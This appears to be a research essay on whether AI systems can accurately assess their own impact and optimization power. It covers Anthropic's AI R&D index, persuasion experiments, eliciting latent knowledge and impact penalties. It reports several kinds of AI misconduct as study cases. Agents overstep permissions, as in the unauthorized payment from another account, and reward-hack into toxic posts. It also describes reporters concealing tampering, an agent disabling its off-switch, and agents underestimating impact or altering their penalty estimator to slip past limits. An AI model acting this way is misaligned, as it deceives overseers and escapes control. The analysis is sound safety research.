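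In September 2026, Anthropic published an index based on how much of the work AI does rather than how much time it saves. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. At its lowest level, AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. At AL5, no human is involved.

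Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings, so the index is partly a self-report. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company names as risks both the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, mentions third-party validation only as a possibility.

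METR's investigation gives some outside evidence. It found that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, which fits the absence of work at AL5. But it doesn't test whether Claude led 26 percent of the work. Infobae reports that before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusions either.

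The 26 percent depends heavily on where the raters draw the line between AL3 and AL4. If 90 percent of the work is at these two levels, about 64 percent is at AL3. A slightly more generous rater that moved one in ten of the AL3 tasks up to AL4 would raise Claude's share from 26 to about 32 percent. The growth since February is harder to explain by generous rating, provided that the same model rated both months in the same way, because a generous rater should have raised the February figure too. Generous rating could still exaggerate the growth if much more of the work was close to the line in August than in February.

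As a simple check, researchers could rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's answers. If the sample included work from both months, Anthropic could also tell whether the model's errors had changed.

The index records who did most of a task, so even a correct rating would not measure impact. A model can do most of a task that a person would have finished just as quickly, or one that nobody would have attempted. It can also have a large effect while doing little of the task, for example by finding an error that would have ruined a month of work.

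### Effects on what people choose

Experimenters can measure how much a model changes people's answers or decisions by assigning some people to talk to the model and others to decide alone. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some participants took the quiz alone. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person, who tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. Participants could earn money for correct answers, and the human persuaders could earn money for successful persuasion.

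When Claude argued for an answer, people chose it 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent when a human persuader did. People chose Claude's answer 88.6 percent of the time when it was correct and 45.7 percent when it was wrong.

These percentages do not yet measure impact, because many people would have chosen the same answer alone. If 70 percent of people taking the quiz alone chose the correct answer, Claude would have raised the share of correct answers by about 19 percentage points when it told the truth, and the share of wrong answers by about 16 points when it misled people. Imp would be 0.10 nats for truthful persuasion and 0.05 nats for deception. The share of people who followed Claude was almost twice as high when it told the truth, but the changes in percentage points would be similar.

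The same design could test whether a model can predict its persuasive effect. As with success rates, before each conversation experimenters would ask the model how likely people are to choose the assigned answer after talking to it, and how likely they are to choose that answer without the conversation. A model that underestimated how many people would have chosen the answer anyway would overstate its influence.

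The experimenters would have to score these predictions over groups, because each person can answer a question for the first time only once, either with the model or without it. They would also need to ask for new predictions as the quiz went on, because Claude's persuasiveness declined over repeated interactions while the human persuaders' did not. A prediction that was accurate for the first question might be too high by the tenth.

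## Arguments for why self-assessment of optimization goes wrong

Five arguments suggest that even a model that predicts the world well may misjudge its own optimization power (Op) and impact (Imp). Most of them rule out only one method of assessment, and the remedy is usually to ask the model for a different forecast. The hardest to answer is that a limit on impact that relies on the model's own estimates favors estimates that are too low.

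### The baseline lies outside the model

A model can't learn its optimization power or impact by introspection alone, because both depend on a baseline in the outside world, and introspection can at best reveal the model's own internal states.

Suppose two copies of a scheduling assistant send the same reminder to two patients. One patient had forgotten her appointment, and the other was already in the waiting room. The two copies could be in identical internal states, but only one changed anything. Comșa and Shanahan use a lenient definition of introspection, but even that covers only reports about internal states, so a correct report that the reminder made a difference would not count as introspection.

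The conclusion seems right, but it rules out only introspection as a way of finding the answer. A doctor can find out whether a drug works by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who didn't. A model that had learned how often patients forget their appointments without reminders could estimate the effect of its reminders in the same way.

The baseline that the model should imagine is harder to specify. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world in which an AI is running with the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching it on. To make the second world a real possibility, they imagine a start signal that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. But if the signal failed, people would probably try again. A forecast of what would actually happen after the failure would then include the same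 AI starting a little later, so the AI's estimated impact could be far too low.

The estimate also depends on how much the AI can predict. In another of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. The election is so close that Alice wins as a result. They count this as a low impact because nobody could have predicted it. They see some benefit in an AI's limited foresight, because it helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones.

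An AI that doesn't understand its effects can wrongly report that it has none. Suppose an AI's messages raise Alice's chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent, by a route the AI doesn't understand. Its impact is 0.37 nats, but if it forecasts a 50 percent chance both with and without its messages, it will estimate its impact as zero. A good world model, rather than better introspection, would fix this error.

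### Optimization that builds up through feedback

A model can assess one response correctly and still miss most of the optimization, if the optimization comes from what happens between responses. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, studies cases where a model's outputs change its surroundings and the changed surroundings become its next input, while its weights stay the same. Pan says a run shows optimization if its score on the stated goal rises from start to end, and calls it in-context reward hacking if harmful side effects also increase.

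In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts about news stories and tried to make each post more engaging than the last. Another model picked the more engaging post, and GPT-4 started the next round from it. Engagement and toxicity both rose over the rounds. GPT-4's first post about a deadly crowd crush in Seoul reported the news and asked for prayers. A later one blamed the country's leaders and warned readers that their city could be next. The increase in toxicity was statistically detectable only after several rounds, so checking only the first post or two would not have revealed it.

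Pan calls this output-refinement, because the model keeps improving an earlier output. In policy-refinement, feedback changes which actions the model is likely to take. For example, an agent based on GPT-3.5 tried to send money from a user's account, but the balance was too low. It tried to add funds and got a second error. It then listed the user's other accounts and paid from one of them without permission. Across a set of simulated tasks, agents tended to break rules more seriously after more errors.

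Selection can produce optimization even if the model's behavior never changes. Suppose 10 percent of a model's posts are angry, and readers always prefer angry posts. The model writes ten drafts, and the software keeps the one that draws the most engagement. The chance that the selected post is angry is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Compared with publishing a single draft, the process has an impact of 0.89 nats. The model could describe perfectly how it writes a draft without revealing the effect of selection.

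Several AIs can also have a large joint impact even when each one estimates its own impact as low. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each AI estimates its impact by assuming the other is switched off, in which case the laser will miss whatever coordinate the first supplies. Both estimates are therefore low, but together the AIs save the Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein offer this as a way to get a useful result from low-impact AIs, but warn that such a group could also do great harm.

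The best reply is that a model can forecast the whole process. If it knew its own rate of angry drafts and the selection rule, it could calculate the 65 percent. A developer could ask it what its posts will look like after ten rounds, then run the rounds and check. Pan recommends testing models over more rounds of feedback, with more kinds of feedback and with deliberate errors. These tests would produce measurements to compare with the model's forecasts.

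This reply works only for feedback the developer knows about. Stopping a model from seeing its own earlier posts may not solve the Twitter problem, because toxicity also rose when four agents competed and each built on the most engaging post by any of them. Pan also didn't ask the models to predict what the feedback would do, so the experiments don't show how accurate their predictions would have been. The experiments used older models, simulated environments and mostly other models as judges, so the size of the effects in real use is uncertain. However, Pan says that similar feedback later led to misalignment in the deployed products Grok and Codex.

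### Reports that match what people believe

Training shapes a model's reports about itself, as it shapes the model's other outputs. If people grade those reports, training favors the ones they would grade highly. Where people can check the facts, an honest report will usually match a report of what people believe, so good grades don't show which kind the model has learned to give. The difference appears only where people can't check, which is where a developer most needs the report.

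In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) develop this argument with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. A video might look good only because the actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must have represented the tampering somewhere, so the developers add a "reporter", a part of the network that they train to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

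The developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters. The "direct translator" converts what the AI has represented about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both answer correctly when the person isn't fooled, so they have identical training error. If the AI later tampers in a way that no person would notice, the direct translator reports the tampering, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

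If the people who provide the answers make mistakes, training favors the human simulator. Suppose a developer trained a coding agent to report how much time it saves, using programmers' own estimates as the correct answers. If the programmers overestimated the savings, as those in METR's early 2025 trial did, a reporter that copied their error would score higher than one that gave the true savings.

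Replacing people's beliefs with measurements solves only part of the problem. A randomized trial can show how much time an agent saves, whatever the programmers think. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar remedy for the vault, in which someone tampers with it in a way that would fool other people, then tells the reporter what really happened. This exposes a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful person who checks for every trick a human could have thought of. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

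Measurements of impact have a similar weakness. Suppose the trial records only how quickly programmers finish, and the agent knows that its code will be hard to maintain next year. A reporter that predicts what the trial would record gets a perfect score without mentioning the maintenance problem. Trials therefore make reports more reliable about the effects they measure, but the reports may still be unreliable about other effects.

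Another approach is to look for the knowledge inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations usually recovered what the models knew, even when their answers were false. This is good evidence that a model can give a false report despite knowing the truth. But a classifier can only find what the model has represented, and a model may never compute its own impact unless a task requires it.

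Developers could also change the training to favor honest reporters, though it is difficult to guarantee that it will. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator might give the same reassuring answer in many situations. A dishonest reporter could vary its answers too, by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video. A more recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a model under several levels of oversight and tells it which level applies. Once the model is in use, the developer asks it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model correctly extending the pattern to an evaluator it has never encountered.

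Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case. They say only that it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training, and don't predict that it would be a human simulator. Their argument is about knowledge that a model has and fails to report, so it doesn't explain errors that come from ignorance.

Models sometimes give reports that seem to come from text about AI rather than from their own state. When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one, and in one answer it said that "traditional language models" have one. A self-estimate computed from a model's forecasts avoids this problem, because forecasts can be scored against outcomes during training. The forecasts can still be biased, as those of Bostock's small transformers probably were.

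### Estimates that change what they estimate

A model's estimate of its own effect can come true because the model acts on it, just as a newspaper's prediction that a bank will fail can come true because customers withdraw their money in response. The estimate changes the model's behavior, which changes the effect, so the effect has no fixed value for the model to discover before it makes the estimate.

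Suppose a coding agent keeps working on a bug only if it predicts a better than 50 percent chance that the bug will be fixed. If it keeps working, it fixes the bug 80 percent of the time. If it gives up, someone else fixes the bug 10 percent of the time, which is also the baseline. Predictions of 80 percent and 10 percent would both be correct, but the agent's impact would be 1.36 nats in the first case and zero in the second.

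Rewarding an agent for accurate predictions could make it less useful. If the agent correctly predicts that its chance of success is p, its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a chance of 80 percent and 0.09 for a chance of 10 percent. An agent trying only to minimize this error would give up, because failure is easier to predict. This differs from the problem where training a model to report a tendency also shifts the tendency, because here the agent's reports are perfectly accurate.

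Sometimes no estimate is correct. Suppose an agent must stop if it expects its impact to exceed 0.5 nats, and its plan would have an impact of 0.7. Any prediction above 0.5 is wrong because the agent then stops and has zero impact, and any prediction of 0.5 or less is wrong because the agent then goes ahead and has an impact of 0.7.

The agent can avoid both problems by making a separate forecast for each option. It can say that its impact will be 0.7 nats if it goes ahead and zero if it stops, and both statements remain correct whatever it decides. This works for a single decision. But in a long task, "going ahead" includes many later decisions, which may depend on later estimates. The developer then has to specify how the agent will make those decisions, or get the forecast from someone else and keep it from the agent.

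### What an impact penalty requires

Self-assessment matters most for proposals to limit an AI's impact. Armstrong and Levinstein want a powerful AI to pursue a simple goal, such as filtering spam, without changing much else. They give it this objective:

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's score on its goal, R is a penalty for impact, and μ is the penalty's weight. The score has a maximum so that the AI can't make up for an enormous impact with an enormous score.

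To calculate R, the AI must predict what the world would be like if it were switched on and if it never were. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing each world by a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. If the only fact were who wins an election, and the AI raised Alice's chance from 50 to 90 percent, R would be 0.4. R depends on the AI's own forecasts, so nobody needs to measure the facts.

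They point out that KL divergence, the basis of Imp, would be infinite if it compared complete descriptions of the two worlds. A complete description includes whether the AI is on, and a world with the AI on has zero probability if the AI never started. Bostock's measure avoids this by comparing only chosen outcomes, such as the next number in a sequence.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a penalty on changes in what an agent could do. The method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. Before each action, the agent predicts how well it could achieve each extra goal if it acts and if it does nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, so increases and decreases in ability both add to it.

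For example, suppose a factory robot could score 10 on a painting goal and 8 on a goal of making parts. A shortcut would add 0.1 to its score on its main task but break a machine, reducing its possible score for making parts from 8 to 2. The penalty before scaling is 6. One version of the method divides this by the total score available after doing nothing, here 18, and multiplies the result by a weight. With Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67, the scaled penalty is 0.22, which is more than the 0.1 gain, so the robot avoids the shortcut. If it wrongly expected its possible score for making parts to fall only to 6, the scaled penalty would be 0.07, which is less than the gain, so it would take the shortcut and break the machine.

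The method worked well in several small grid worlds, where even five randomly generated extra goals were enough to discourage side effects. But the agents learned their predictions over 6,000 practice episodes in which they could break things, whereas a deployed agent would have to predict damage it had never caused.

A forecast of "doing nothing" can easily go wrong, as in an example where an agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. The agent's only extra goal was to stay on. Under the experiment's settings, disabling the switch immediately had a value of 250, while doing nothing had a value of 249 because the agent could still disable the switch one step later. The penalty for disabling it was therefore only 1, although a comparison with actual shutdown would have made it 250. Turner and colleagues solve this by comparing acting once and then doing nothing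 for several steps with doing nothing throughout.

Correct forecasts can also lead to bad behavior if impact is measured against the wrong baseline. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have destroyed it. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the robot incurs a penalty for as long as the vase survives, so it could collect the reward and then throw the vase away. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) call low impact "elusive" to formalize.

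### Why limits favor low estimates

If a penalty depends on an agent's own estimate of its impact, the agent can reduce the penalty by having less impact or by underestimating it. Having less impact usually lowers the agent's score on the main task, but underestimating it doesn't. Training and planning under such a penalty will therefore tend to favor underestimates, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Africa and Ting found that models inflated their own grades more when those grades set their reward, which shows that training can distort self-assessment in this way.

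Suppose an agent always reports 71 percent of its true impact, and the limit is 0.5 nats. A plan with an impact of 0.70 nats is reported as 0.497 nats and passes. If the proportion never changed, the developer could correct for it by lowering the limit to 0.355 nats. But if further training under the limit reduced the proportion to 50 percent, plans with an impact of up to 0.71 nats would pass again.

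Choosing among plans can cause the same problem even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose an agent considers many plans that all have a true impact of 0.70 nats. Its estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it chooses the plan with the lowest estimate.

| Plans considered | Average underestimate for the chosen plan (standard deviations) | Average estimate for the chosen plan (nats) | Chance that at least one plan passes a 0.5-nat limit |
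|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.38 | Over 99.9% |

If the agent searches 100 plans and none meets the limit, it will usually still find one that appears to. A more capable agent can search more plans, which makes the problem worse unless its estimates also improve.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that all plans have the same impact and that their errors are independent. Real plans differ in their impact, so the plan with the lowest estimate will often have a lower impact too. If the true impacts follow a bell curve and vary as much as the errors, about half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is real. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, and an error that affects every plan equally doesn't change which plan the agent chooses. If half of the variance in the errors were shared in this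 way, choosing among 100 plans would produce an underestimate of about 1.8 standard deviations instead of 2.5. But a shared error can itself be an underestimate, which would make every plan look safer than it is.

Armstrong and Levinstein raise the more direct worry that the AI might be able to modify the system it uses to estimate probabilities, and therefore to calculate the penalty R. They consider the reply that an AI committed to low impact would ensure that its modified version also had a low impact, but they don't find it fully reassuring. If the penalty is defined as whatever number a certain component produces, the AI could reduce the penalty just by changing that component.

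Bostock guessed that explicit world models reduce bias, but warned that penalties on impact might bring it back. Both ideas are untested. An experiment could train agents with and without a penalty based on their own impact estimates, then compare those estimates with measured impact. If Bostock is right about penalties, the penalized agents should underestimate their impact more, even if both groups started with equally accurate world models.

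### Using a separate estimator

A developer could have another model make the estimate instead of the agent. This would lose little useful information, because the agent has no special knowledge of how the world will respond. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses outside evaluators to score how far each action departs from a cautious alternative, and adjusts the strength of the penalty according to the observed harm.

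A separate estimator helps most if it judges only the plan the agent has already chosen. In the example with 100 plans, the agent's estimate for its chosen plan averages 0.45 nats. A second estimate with independent errors would average the correct 0.70, and the plan would pass only 2 percent of the time.

This protection weakens if the agent can keep submitting plans. Each plan has about a 0.05 percent chance of passing both estimators, so the chance that at least one passes is 5 percent among 100 plans and 40 percent among 1,000. Training the agent on the second estimator's scores would also teach it to find plans that this estimator underrates. A developer should therefore limit resubmissions and keep at least one estimator out of both planning and training.

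The errors also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. Two models that learned from similar data may overlook the same side effect, so the second estimate wouldn't catch it. If people graded the estimator's training examples, it could learn to output what people believe, just as a reporter could. A separate estimator has no reward to gain from misreporting, but it may still forecast poorly.

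For a service with many similar users, the developer could check the estimator by withholding the agent from a small random share of them. Comparing their outcomes with everyone else's would measure the agent's impact without relying on either model's account of the baseline. The check would miss rare harms, as well as effects that spread from one group to the other, such as a change in the price of something both groups buy.
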